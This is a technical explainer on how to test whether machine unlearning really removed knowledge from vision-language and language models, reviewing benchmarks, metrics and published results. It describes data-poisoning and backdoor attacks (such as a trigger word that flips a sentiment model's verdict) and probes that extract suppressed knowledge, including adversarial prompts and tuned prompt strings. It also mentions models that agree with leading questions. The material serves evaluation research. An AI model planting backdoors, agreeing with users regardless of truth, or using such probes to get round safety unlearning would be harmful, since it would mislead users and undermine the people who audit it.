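A tester might show the model Montenegro's portrait and ask what genre this person writes in. To answer, the model usually has to distinguish her face from others, link it to her name, and have the genre stored under that name. Unlearning can disrupt any of these. If only the link breaks, the model can still distinguish her face and recite her biography when a user types her name, but it can't get from the face to the biography. Training on portraits can also create a shortcut from the face directly to "historical fiction" that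 works without the name. A wrong answer to the portrait question doesn't show which part failed, so the tester needs other inputs.

### Four ways to ask

| Condition | Input | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Image with question | Her portrait and "What genre does this person write in?" | Recognizing her, and a route from her face to the genre |
| Text-only elicitation | "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" with no image | Knowledge stored under her name |
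| Image-only elicitation | Her portrait and "Describe this picture." | Recognizing her and volunteering her name or a fact about her |
| Transfer test | Her name and four portraits, one of them hers | A route from her name back to her face |

Image-only elicitation still includes a few words, because these models need an instruction. The words must not name Montenegro or hint at the answer, so even "Describe this author" gives away too much. The weakness of this condition is low sensitivity, since a model that recognizes her may describe only her glasses and the bookshelf behind her. The tester therefore has to measure the memorization gap separately in each condition.

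A transfer test uses a task unlike those in the unlearning run, such as writing a caption or retrieving the right picture. Captioning is new to models trained on questions, but not to those of Dontsov and colleagues, who trained theirs on captions. Retrieval reverses the direction of an ordinary image question, going from text to a picture. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) proposes testing this reverse access to an identity, and also testing whether someone could identify a person by combining several separate observations.

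### How a leading question turns an image test into a text test

Suppose the tester shows the portrait and asks, "Is this Carmen Montenegro, the historical novelist?" The question supplies both her name and her genre, so a model that can't recognize her face may still say yes, either because it has learned from text that the two go together or because it tends to agree with users. Multiple-choice options reveal less, but they still include the right answer as text.

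Two controls expose the problem. The tester can repeat the question with a blank picture, and if accuracy hardly falls, the words alone were enough. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can also show someone else's portrait and compute

recognition = share of yes answers to the right face − share of yes answers to a wrong face

A model that always agrees scores zero.

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a leading question without these controls. The researchers applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using photographs of ten public figures. Each method was meant to make the model forget three of them, including the football manager Alex Ferguson. The researchers asked for the person's name, reworded the request as "Please identify the person in the image", and then asked whether the person was, for example, Alex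 Ferguson. The table gives percentages of test photographs for the original model and five of the methods.

| Model | Names a forgotten person | Same, reworded request | Says yes to a forgotten person's name | Says yes to a retained person's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 2.0 | 76.7 | 94.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.3 | 0.3 | 84.7 | 46.6 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 7.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
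| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 99.3 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 99.4 |

Rewording the request made little difference to most of these methods. The exception was RMU, where it cut the model's success at naming the people it was meant to forget from 46% to 2%, and at naming the retained people from 40.6% to 4.1%. The first drop doesn't show better forgetting, because the model had mostly stopped giving correct answers to that wording for anyone.

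The yes-or-no question changed the results much more. After unlearning with RAZOR, the model named a forgotten person in 6% of photographs but agreed with the suggested name in 93%. Lin and colleagues take such results as a sign that visual associations may survive unlearning. They may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish recognition from a tendency to say yes. The correct answer for every retained person was yes, so a model that always agreed would get a perfect score for retention and zero for forgetting. The SimNPO results are a reason for caution, because the model agreed more often about forgotten people than about retained ones, although it could name hardly anyone in either group. The study also has no retrained reference, so we don't know how often a model that was never trained on the Ferguson photographs would say yes to his name.

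HFRU did best, and a general tendency to answer no can't explain its result, because the model still agreed in 99% of cases about the retained people. However, the test covered only three forgotten people, and the researchers who ran it also developed HFRU. HFRU retrains only the vision encoder, which text-only questions don't use, so its text-only answers must match the original model's, apart from random variation in sampling. If the forget set includes written facts that the retain set lacks, HFRU can't pass a text-only test, however well it does on photographs.

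### GEMMU's results by input type

Chew and colleagues report results on image questions and text-only questions separately for every method in their GEMMU benchmark. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Forgotten, with image | Forgotten, text only | Retained, with image | Retained, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | 85.25 |
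| RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 85.28 |
| SCRUB | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 | 87.04 |
| GADiff | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 68.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.76 | 65.97 | 64.83 | 67.90 |

RMU trains the model so that forgotten material pushes its internal state toward a random direction. This nearly eliminated correct answers to image questions but lowered text-only accuracy by only 2.4 points. Chew and colleagues call this removing an association, because the model no longer connects the picture to the concept but can still answer questions that name the concept. GADiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, suppressed correct answers to both kinds of question. Chew and colleagues call that removing the whole concept. GADiff also lowered accuracy on retained concepts by 30 points with images and 17 without.

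Their classification uses only the results on forgotten concepts, so it also counts plain gradient ascent as removing whole concepts. Across all three kinds of question in the benchmark, the model lost about 50% of its original score on forgotten concepts after gradient ascent, with either images or text. On retained concepts, it lost 53% with images and 47% with text. Gradient ascent therefore damaged forgotten and retained concepts about equally instead of removing particular ones.

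RMU's score of 2.48% is suspiciously low. GEMMU's published examples have four options, so a model that could not recognize the picture's subject would get about 25% right by guessing. A score this far below chance means the model either avoids the right answer or fails to give a usable one. A model retrained without the concept would be unlikely to do either.

The text-only score of 83.91% needs just as much care, because GEMMU has no retrained reference. The benchmark's concepts are real, and a great deal of text describes a landmark such as Berlin Cathedral, so a model retrained without the benchmark's examples would almost certainly still place it in Germany. The surviving text knowledge is therefore not by itself evidence of residual influence from those examples. It does show that RMU's effect on pictures did not carry over to names.

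Text and image scores can also start at very different levels. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.5 out of 100 for its written answers when the question named the concept but only 15.8 when the question showed a picture, so the image score had little room to fall. A method's pattern on one model also does not predict its pattern on another. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained material. It hardly affected Qwen, but it cut LLaVA's text scores by 71% and its image scores by 45%, the reverse of RMU's pattern.

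### Removing the association or the whole concept

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has failed if text knowledge survives. Chew and colleagues count it against SCRUB, and Dontsov and colleagues want a model to lose both the face and the biography. Huo and colleagues want the model to stop recognizing a person in pictures but still answer text questions about them and keep its general ability to interpret images. Sarwar and colleagues lean toward this view, describing the target as the components that bind vision and language.

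The method that Huo and colleagues propose, also called MMUnlearner, updates a parameter only if

(gradient on the forgotten image questions)² ÷ (gradient on the material to keep)² ≥ 1

The gradient measures how sensitive the model's error is to that parameter. The material to keep includes text questions about the people whose faces the model should forget. On MLLMU-Bench, the method lowered LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about forgotten people from 45.8% to 31.2%, and on text questions from 38.4% to 34.2%. In one example, when given the portrait of Anika Graves, an invented architect, the unlearned model described her as a marine biologist. When asked about her by name, it still gave her correct year of birth.

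Huo and colleagues also report that standard methods, trained on the same image questions, removed textual knowledge more readily than visual knowledge. Gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's image accuracy by 2.6 points and its text accuracy by 5.9. But text accuracy for the retained people also fell by 5.3 points, so nearly all of the loss in text accuracy was general damage to the model.

Once the forget set is fixed, the reference model's behavior determines what deletion requires. If the forget set consists of Montenegro's portraits and the questions about them, while her written profile stays in the retain set, the reference can't recognize her but can answer questions that give her name. Correct deletion then produces the result Huo and colleagues want. If the forget set also includes the profile, and nothing else describes her, the reference can only guess, whether it is given her portrait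 or her name. A method that preserved the textual knowledge would then have failed to remove some of the forget set's influence. If the forget set contains only the profile, the reference may still name her from a portrait but have to guess her genre.

The same reasoning shows a gap in the MMUnlearner definition. Huo and colleagues require the unlearned model to behave as if it had never encountered the person's images in this stage of training, but to keep the textual knowledge. These requirements are compatible only if the model could have learned the facts from something other than the image questions. If those questions were the only source of Graves's profession, a model retrained without them would not know it even when given her name. The experiments include no retrained model that could be used to check this.

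Someone still has to choose the forget set. Yoon and colleagues observe that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his works, quotations from them, or discussion of their adaptations. Asking a model to stop identifying a person from photographs is different from asking it to forget that person's whole history, and each request needs its own reference model.

### How the benchmarks treat the two inputs

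| Benchmark | Material | Test inputs | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 200 invented authors, with 3,770 captioned images and 4,000 text questions | Image questions and captioning, combined in one score | Yes, trained on the retain set |
| FIUBench | Invented people with 20 questions each | A face with a question, plus privacy attacks | Yes, trained on the retain set |
| UMU-Bench | 653 personal profiles | Matched image and text-only questions | The consistency check uses none |
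| GEMMU | 139 real concepts | Image and text-only questions, reported separately | No |

Dontsov and colleagues calculate CLEAR's forget score as the harmonic mean of three scores between 0 and 1. These are the overlap in wording with the stored answer, the probability of the right option in multiple-choice image questions, and a rescaled truth ratio for captions. With 20 authors to forget, the original model scored 0.35 and the reference 0.19. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know", came closest to the reference at 0.22.

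The results are less encouraging on a second measure, CLEAR's version of forget quality, which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference and equals 1 for a perfect match. The original model already scored 0.85, and none of the 11 methods did better. DPO scored 0.84, so although it brought the combined score most of the way to the reference's, it did not bring the distribution of truth ratios any closer.

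The combined score can't show which input still elicits a fact. A harmonic mean also falls sharply when any one part is low. For example, parts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 give about 0.03, which looks like almost complete forgetting though two of the three parts are still high.

Dontsov and colleagues also varied the data used for unlearning. DPO's forget score was 0.42 after unlearning on text, 0.23 on images and 0.28 on both. The original model scored 0.35, so unlearning on text alone did not lower the score, which depends largely on images. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning both kinds of data together works better than unlearning either alone, but the DPO scores don't fit this. The paper's main results also give 0.22, not 0.28, for DPO on both kinds of data, so small differences between these runs deserve little weight. The only reference model was trained on the retain set, which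 excludes both the text and the images of the forgotten authors. A run that unlearned only the text should be compared with a reference that kept the images.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) introduced FIUBench, which tests whether a model still connects invented faces with private details. The benchmark also uses membership inference and adversarial prompts that try to extract the details. None of the four methods tested did well on both forgetting and general usefulness, and the apparent performance of a method based on preference optimization changed when the evaluation included membership inference. Because the benchmark's questions come with a face, a model could match the reference on them and still reveal the details when given only the person's name.

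UMU-Bench asks matched questions with and without an image to detect knowledge that disappears with one type of input but persists with the other, according to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026). *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) found that methods designed without regard to input type produced inconsistent forgetting across the two. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tests whether unlearning real-world knowledge through one type of input carries over to the other.

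Consistency between text and image inputs is a poor target by itself because it compares the unlearned model with itself rather than with the retrained reference model. If retained documents describe a person by name and the forget set contains every portrait of them, correct deletion should make the answers inconsistent.

### Reading a full grid

All the numbers in this example are invented. The forget set consists of portraits of 20 made-up authors, with questions and answers about each author's name, genre and birthplace. The retain set includes a written biography of each author, without pictures. After unlearning, the tester uses ten new portraits of each author, 200 in all. In the image-only condition, a description is a success if it includes the right name. In the retrieval task, the model chooses from four portraits, so chance is 25%.

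| Condition | Original model | Reference model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with question | 90% | 20% | 22% |
| Text only | 92% | 85% | 60% |
| Image only, neutral instruction | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Retrieval from four portraits | 88% | 25% | 55% |

When given both the image and the question, the original model scores 90%, which confirms that it learned the material. The reference model has never seen these faces and scores 20% by guessing common genres and birthplaces. The unlearned model scores 22%, almost the same as the reference, so its results on this kind of question are consistent with deletion.

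With text alone, the original model scores 92%, only 7 points above the reference's 85%, because the biographies supply most of the same facts. Correct deletion should leave the score at about 85%. The unlearned model's 60% is too low, so the method has damaged or suppressed knowledge that the retained data support. Without a reference, a tester would probably have complained instead that too much knowledge had survived.

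**Image only.** The original model names 40% of the portraits correctly, which is high enough to detect a change. The reference scores zero because its training data included the names but never paired them with faces. The unlearned model names 24 of the 200 portraits correctly, which is unlikely to be luck and suggests residual influence. The tester should check how many different authors those 24 portraits show, since repeated correct answers for the same face aren't independent findings.

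**Retrieval.** The original model picks the right portrait 88% of the time, and the reference model does no better than chance. The unlearned model picks it 55% of the time, 30 points above the reference. Unlearning has apparently left much of the connection between names and faces intact, although the model no longer answers questions about the faces.

The rows use different tasks, so their raw percentages aren't comparable. The share of the memorization gap that remains is easier to compare:

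remaining share = (unlearned − reference) ÷ (original − reference)

This gives 3% for image questions, 30% for image-only descriptions and 48% for retrieval. For text-only questions it gives −357%, which is meaningless because the calculation divides by a gap of only 7 points. The tester should report the 25-point shortfall in that row instead.

The interpretation of the text-only row depends on whether the biographies are in the forget set. If they were, the reference might score about 20% on those questions, and the same 60% from the unlearned model would be evidence of residual influence.

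## Testing for skills and habits learned from the forgotten data

Training data can teach a model more than the facts it contains. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems) from another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics, and the other company demands that the developer remove the influence of the traces.

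An unlearned model that refuses every problem in the forget set, however a tester words it, may still solve new problems better than it could have without training on the traces. Such a skill is a *derived capability*, something the model learned from the forget set that extends beyond its examples. The term also covers habits, such as a writing style or a way of using software tools, and hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted.

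The unlearned model's scores alone can't show how much of its skill comes from the forgotten traces. If it solves 69% of new problems, much of that may come from textbooks in the retain set. The reference model's score shows how well a model can do when trained only on the retained data. If the retain set includes a second, licensed collection of similar traces, the reference may be just as good at mathematics as the original model, and a correct deletion would leave the skill intact.

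### Measuring how much of an effect remains

An ordinary check of general ability might use the same mathematics exam. In that check the target is the original model's score, and any fall counts as a cost. In a test for a derived capability the target is the reference's score, so a fall may be exactly what deletion requires. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before unlearning, name the effect that the forget set plausibly had and choose a way to measure it.
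2. Compare the original and the reference on an existing test of that skill. Continue only if they differ by clearly more than the noise floor.
3. Write new tasks that share no prompts with the forget set, and confirm that the two models differ on these as well. For the traces, old problems with new numbers are too close.
4. Run the unlearned model on the new tasks and locate its score between the other two.

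The third step also guards against the possibility that the chosen test exaggerates the difference by chance. In the fourth step, the tester can use the remaining share from the portrait example: (unlearned − reference) ÷ (original − reference).

Suppose the original model solves 72% of 1,000 new problems, the reference 60% and the unlearned model 69%. The unlearned model scores 9 points above the reference and the original scores 12 points above it, so the remaining share is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. A share of 0% means that the unlearned model matches the reference on this measure, and 100% means that unlearning didn't change the score.

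A low share can be misleading, because a method that damages the model in general will also lower its mathematics score. The tester should also test a skill on which the original and the reference score about the same, such as translation. If the unlearned model got worse at translation by a similar amount, general damage probably caused the fall in mathematics. The tester should count refusals separately, because a model that refused all 1,000 problems would have a remaining share of −500% whether or not it had kept the skill. A skill that seems to be gone may also return after a little further training.

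### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training examples to change how a model behaves. It makes a good test of derived capabilities because the experimenter knows what effect the forget set had, and that effect isn't a fact the model could simply refuse to repeat. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned a training set, trained a model on it, gave an unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples, and measured whether the effect remained. They used a small image classifier (ResNet-18, trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10) and a language model (GPT-2, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive). Each of the eight unlearning methods could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

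A targeted attack makes the classifier mislabel particular test images. A backdoor makes the language model give the attacker's chosen verdict on any review that contains a trigger word, such as "Disney". An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy.

We can calculate the remaining share for the indiscriminate attack. The original model, trained with 1,250 poisoned images, had a test accuracy of 69.62%, while a model retrained without them reached 89.24%.

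| Method, after ten passes through the data | Test accuracy | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retained images | 86.69% | 13% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% | 26% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% | 130% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 43.26% | 234% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 404% |

The shares above 100% indicate damage. The formula can't separate the effect of poisoning from that of a clumsy unlearning method, because both lower the model's accuracy. Gradient ascent left the classifier guessing among ten categories. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from the original on the forget set and imitate it elsewhere, completely fails against this attack. But by these figures, it recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

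The shares also depend on the retrained model's accuracy, which may be too low. Its listed accuracy rises from 87.04% after two passes to 89.24% after ten, but the original model was trained for 100 passes. If full retraining had reached 93%, the best method's share would be 27% instead of 13%.

Further training on the retained images worked best against the indiscriminate attack but typically failed against the targeted one. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. A tester who measured only general accuracy would have missed the planted errors, so a low remaining share on one measure doesn't show that the forget set's other effects are gone.

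A fourth kind of poison provides a reference value without any retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. For each example they then computed

I = (g · ξ) ÷ (ε × ‖g‖)

where ξ is the added noise, ε its standard deviation, and g the gradient of the model's error with respect to the clean input. In a model that never trained on the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, so the values of I average zero with a standard deviation of one. Training on the noisy examples pushes the average above zero. Most of the eight methods looked successful under a standard membership-inference attack, but this measure still detected the noise after every one of them. The noise has to be in the data before training, so the measure suits experiments better than real deletion requests.

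Poisoned data may be harder to remove than ordinary data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, in simpler models built on the classifier's features, poisoned examples shifted the parameters much farther than randomly chosen clean ones. The shift was nearly at right angles to the updates that clean data produce, which would explain why further training on clean data doesn't undo it. Mathematical skill learned from reasoning traces presumably overlaps more with what the retained data teach, so the failures to remove poison are only weak evidence about how unlearning would affect such a skill.

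Some poisons are also easier to remove than others. *MUBox* (2025) tested backdoors with 5,000 poisoned images on the same type of classifier and data set, and all but five of its methods neutralized them while keeping accuracy high. When the attacker instead changed the labels of training images, several methods improved general accuracy but left the attack's success rate high.

The owner of a poisoned model may find only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that retraining then fails too, because the examples still in the data teach the model the trigger again. A reference trained on that data would show the backdoor, and an unlearned model that also showed it would pass the comparison. This result would be correct about the influence of the examples the owner found, but the backdoor would remain.

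### Facts displaced by false ones

Training on a forget set can also take away knowledge a model already had. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested in *RESTOR* whether unlearning brings it back. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They then trained Llama-3 8B on the passages. The model also got worse at the same kinds of fact about people the passages never mentioned.

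The reference here is the model before it was trained on the passages. An earlier checkpoint is usually only a proxy for a retrained model, but here the forget set was all the data in the last stage of training, so the checkpoint is missing nothing else. Training did far more harm when each passage included five correct facts about unrelated subjects alongside the false ones than when the passages contained only false facts. The table gives accuracy on the original facts, with the remaining share in brackets.

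| Model | False facts only | False facts among unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 65.84% | 65.84% |
| Original | 61.46% | 44.45% |
| Negative preference optimization | 63.12% (62%) | 63.91% (9%) |
| KL divergence | 62.10% (85%) | 44.65% (99%) |
| Gradient ascent | 49.32% (377%) | 38.03% (130%) |

Negative preference optimization ended 2.72 points below the reference in the first version and 1.93 points below in the second. Those results are close, yet the remaining shares are 62% and 9%. The difference arises because the formula divides by a gap of only 4.38 points in the first case and by 21.39 in the second. If each of the three scores has a standard error of s, and the errors are independent, then the standard error of a remaining share r is approximately

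(s ÷ |original − reference|) × √(1 + r² + (1 − r)²)

With about 1,000 facts, s is about 1.5 points, so the standard error of the share is about 42 percentage points in the first version and 10 in the second. The true errors are probably smaller because all the models answer the same questions, but 62% is still far too uncertain to report without the scores used to calculate it.

In a version with four unrelated facts per passage, Rezaei and colleagues also examined the questions that the reference model answered correctly and the original model got wrong.

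| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 73.40% | 20.21% | 6.38% |
| KL divergence | 39.23% | 49.72% | 11.05% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28% | 66.31% | 12.41% |

A test that measured only whether the false answer was gone would have scored all three methods between 88% and 94%, but the share of correct answers they restored ranges from 21% to 73%. The 73% slightly understates the best method, because the researchers chose questions that the reference had answered correctly, and even a second run of the reference wouldn't get all of them right.

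That method's success depended on the kind of harm. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five famous people, so that the model was trained on a lot of nonsense about each of them. Accuracy on those people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.41%. Even the best method left about 96% of the loss, although all three again had access to the passages.

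The design may also partly explain the successes. Rezaei and colleagues deliberately had the harmful training and the unlearning adjust the same small set of added parameters. In principle, a developer could have recovered the reference model exactly by removing those parameters. This would not work for influence that has spread through a whole model during pretraining.

### Text that the forget set could have taught

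The skill to test is less obvious when the forget set is a novel or a collection of toxic comments. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate test material automatically. They train the original model further on the forget set and look for new sentences that this makes more probable, reasoning that the forget set can teach whatever those sentences contain. They repeatedly reword the sentences to move them away from the forget set in the model's internal representation, then keep about 100 that are fluent, far enough away, and still more probable after the further training.

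They applied two unlearning methods to three language models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments, and the biology papers from WMDP. They then used seven common measures of forgetting to score each of the 18 unlearned models on both the forget set and the new sentences. The average scores on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). This happened in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, but in only 17 of the 42 for the toxic comments. The new sentences usually looked less forgotten than the forget set, though in nine of the 77 cases they looked more forgotten.

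These results are good evidence that a score on the forget set doesn't predict a score on related text. They are much weaker evidence of residual influence, because Jia and colleagues didn't compare against a retrained model, which they considered too expensive. A model trained on only the other 11 novels may assign just as high a probability to a sentence that a model could have learned from the forgotten novel. The size of the difference also depends partly on how the researchers selected the new sentences, since it generally grew as they required sentences farther from the forget set.

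Their opening example shows why the retrained reference matters. They expected a model that had unlearned the novel to do worse on fan fiction based on it, and found that fan fiction less similar to the novel tended to look less forgotten. But the original model had also trained on the fan fiction, and only the novel was in the forget set. A model retrained without the novel would still have trained on the fan fiction, so knowledge of those stories is consistent with the novel having been deleted.

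Jia and colleagues have a different goal, which is to remove all the knowledge and behaviour that a model could derive from the forget set, as a copyright or safety case might demand. They accept that their test isn't needed when the aim is to delete exact records. Their sentences would still be useful for the third step of the procedure above. Because the novel and the comments were added through fine-tuning, a reference would have taken one more training run per model. The tester could then keep the sentences on which the original and the reference clearly differ and score the unlearned model on those.

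### Whether deletion has to remove a useful skill

If the reference model, retrained without the traces, is worse at mathematics, a correctly unlearned model has to become worse too. Yoon and colleagues admit that this is often uncomfortable but say it follows from the definition.

If the developer objects that its model could have learned the same skill from licensed data, it can train the model on that data after the deletion. The tester would then give the reference model the same extra training, so any remaining difference would again be due only to the forget set. This problem hardly arises for most personal deletion requests, because leaving out one person's records has little effect on the reference model's general ability.

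A harder case involves two unauthorized collections of traces, either of which is enough to teach the skill. Deleting one leaves the skill in place, because the model can still learn it from the other. Deleting the second then removes the skill entirely. A developer who receives both requests has to end up with a model that learned from neither collection. Deletion isn't meant to divide credit between the two owners, so it doesn't matter that the whole loss of the skill comes with whichever request is last.

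Yoon and colleagues conclude that a method designed to keep a skill the forget set taught may be valuable as suppression or editing, but isn't unlearning. The case for a separate name is strong here because the company that owns the traces may care far more about the advantage they gave a rival's model than about whether the model can recite them. If the developer announces that its model has "unlearned" the traces, the company will reasonably assume the advantage is gone.

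Many existing methods would tend to preserve a skill learned from the forget set, because they penalize the model for drifting from the original on general data. When the original's skill on that data came partly from the forget set, the penalty keeps the model from matching the reference. A developer may still have good reasons to use such a method, particularly if the data's owner only wants the model to stop reproducing the owner's text. The developer can then say that it has suppressed the traces and kept the skill, and publish the three scores so that the owner can see how much of the gain remains.

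## Probing with repeated sampling, hints and further training

A model can fail every test question and still hold information that would appear in its answers under other conditions. An *elicitation probe* is any procedure meant to reveal knowledge that a plain question does not.

| Probe | What it adds to a plain question | What a higher score than the reference's suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Many answers to the same question, drawn at random from the model's predictions | The forgotten answer is still more probable than retraining would have left it |
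| Related context | Background or a hint in the prompt | The model needs only a cue to reach the answer |
| Brief further training | A few updates on related or unrelated data | The parameters still hold much of what the answer requires |
| Lower numerical precision | Coarser rounding of the parameters, with no new data | Unlearning made changes too small to survive rounding |
| Reading activations | A look at the numbers inside the model | The model still computes something that its answers don't reveal |

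Adversarial prompting, in which someone words a request to get around a model's restrictions, can also bring out suppressed answers.

The tester must run every probe identically on the reference model, because a probe can supply an answer as well as reveal one. Suppose the unlearned model names Carmen Montenegro's genre after the tester gives it a few pages about her. If the reference model does the same after receiving the same pages, the answer probably came from the pages. Only the amount by which the unlearned model outperforms the reference is evidence of residual influence.

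### Sampling many answers

Most unlearning tests take the model's most probable token at each step, whereas deployed chatbots usually sample tokens at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, and the top-p setting limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Random sampling may occasionally produce an answer that never appears when the model always takes the most probable token.

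Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often the forgotten answer appears at least once among k sampled answers. They drew 200 answers per question, because estimating from a larger pool gives steadier results than drawing exactly k. If c of the n answers in the pool are right, the chance that a random selection of k includes a right one is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two right answers in 200, the chance is 1% for a single answer and 75% for 100 answers.

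They applied this to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU's invented authors. Another model judged whether each reply implied the stored answer, and the table gives the percentage of forget-set questions with at least one reply that did.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Reference | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
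| Negative preference optimization | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The reference model's scores support a narrower conclusion than that of Reisizadeh and colleagues, who conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The reference model never trained on these authors, yet it gives the stored answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts, presumably because many answers are guessable and the judging model makes some mistakes. Gradient difference exceeds the reference by 21 points and negative preference optimization by 12, which is good evidence of residual influence. BLUR-NPO stays below the reference at every number of attempts, so its 55% isn't evidence of a leak.

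An average can still hide a leak on particular questions. When asked about the main subject of an invented author's books, the reference still answered "psychology" in the most revealing of its 128 replies, while BLUR-NPO gave the correct answer, "leadership". The reference can also answer correctly. On a news question about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, it gave the right number, 669, within 64 attempts, perhaps because a number close to 666 is an easy guess.

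RULE, the researchers' own method, samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing replies to the forget set. Its result of 4.1% is far below the retrained reference model's 62.2%, which fits the goal of non-disclosure better than the goal of deletion.

The sampling settings also affect the result. With top-p at 0.2, the TOFU scores hardly rose with more attempts, even at a high temperature, because such a low top-p excludes improbable tokens. The tester should therefore use the settings of the intended deployment for both models.

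### Hints and background in the prompt

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context relearning, in which the tester puts a book summary or other background into the prompt before asking about the forgotten material. To look for residual influence, the tester has to leave the answer out of the background. Including the answer lets the tester check whether the unlearned model is blocking the subject. For example, if the background states a book's genre, a reference model can usually repeat it, so an unlearned model that can't is blocking the subject. The survey notes that some models avoid a forgotten subject even when the prompt supplies context.

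A prompt can raise a score without containing any readable facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier test in which a 100-token string, tuned to raise the score, brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP's biology questions. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string could have contained the answers.

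This calculation shows only that the string had room for the answers. Its makers tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it isn't obvious how the other answers would have got in. Feng and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a small Llama model on the benchmark's answers, used the trained model to tune a string, and then gave that string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the rise as knowledge injected by the string, although the string may also have helped the model use biology it already knew. In either case, a tester who saw a similar rise in an unlearned model couldn't attribute it to the forget set without running the same string on a reference model.

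### What further training can teach

Relearning, the most widely used probe of this kind, means training the unlearned model a little more and then testing it again. Feng and colleagues show why the result can mislead. They took Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although they describe the two sets of questions as being about different people. The model had presumably learned the format and the kinds of answer that tend to be right. An unlearned model could improve in the same way without retaining any of the information it was meant to unlearn.

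One safeguard is to train on data that can't supply the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5. They chose one target book by each author and further trained the unlearned model only on examples that never mention that title. For example, the original model completed a list of books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti with *Le Petit Sultan*, while the unlearned model completed it with "Tensor Law". After further training on examples that mention only his book *Promise by the Seine*, the model again gave *Le Petit Sultan*.

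This worked for over 70% of the targets when the unlearning had been brief, and for fewer when it had gone on longer. On TOFU, success declined after about 40 steps of relearning. Relearning on *Harry Potter* excerpts that excluded both of her names also recovered the name Hermione Granger. A reference model is unlikely to produce a title like *Le Petit Sultan* from examples about another book, so recovering one is strong evidence of residual influence even without a reference to compare against.

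Their experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. They trained unlearned models on general public information that didn't directly answer any test question, and had GPT-4 score the models' replies. The original model's average score was 5.92, which fell to 1.67 after gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after relearning. The unlearned model had been producing garbled text, so some of the rise may have come from restored fluency. A model trained without the forget set might also have known much of the same biology.

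Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on just five retained examples raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have kept most of that knowledge. This is strong evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge, but it doesn't show which training data the knowledge came from.

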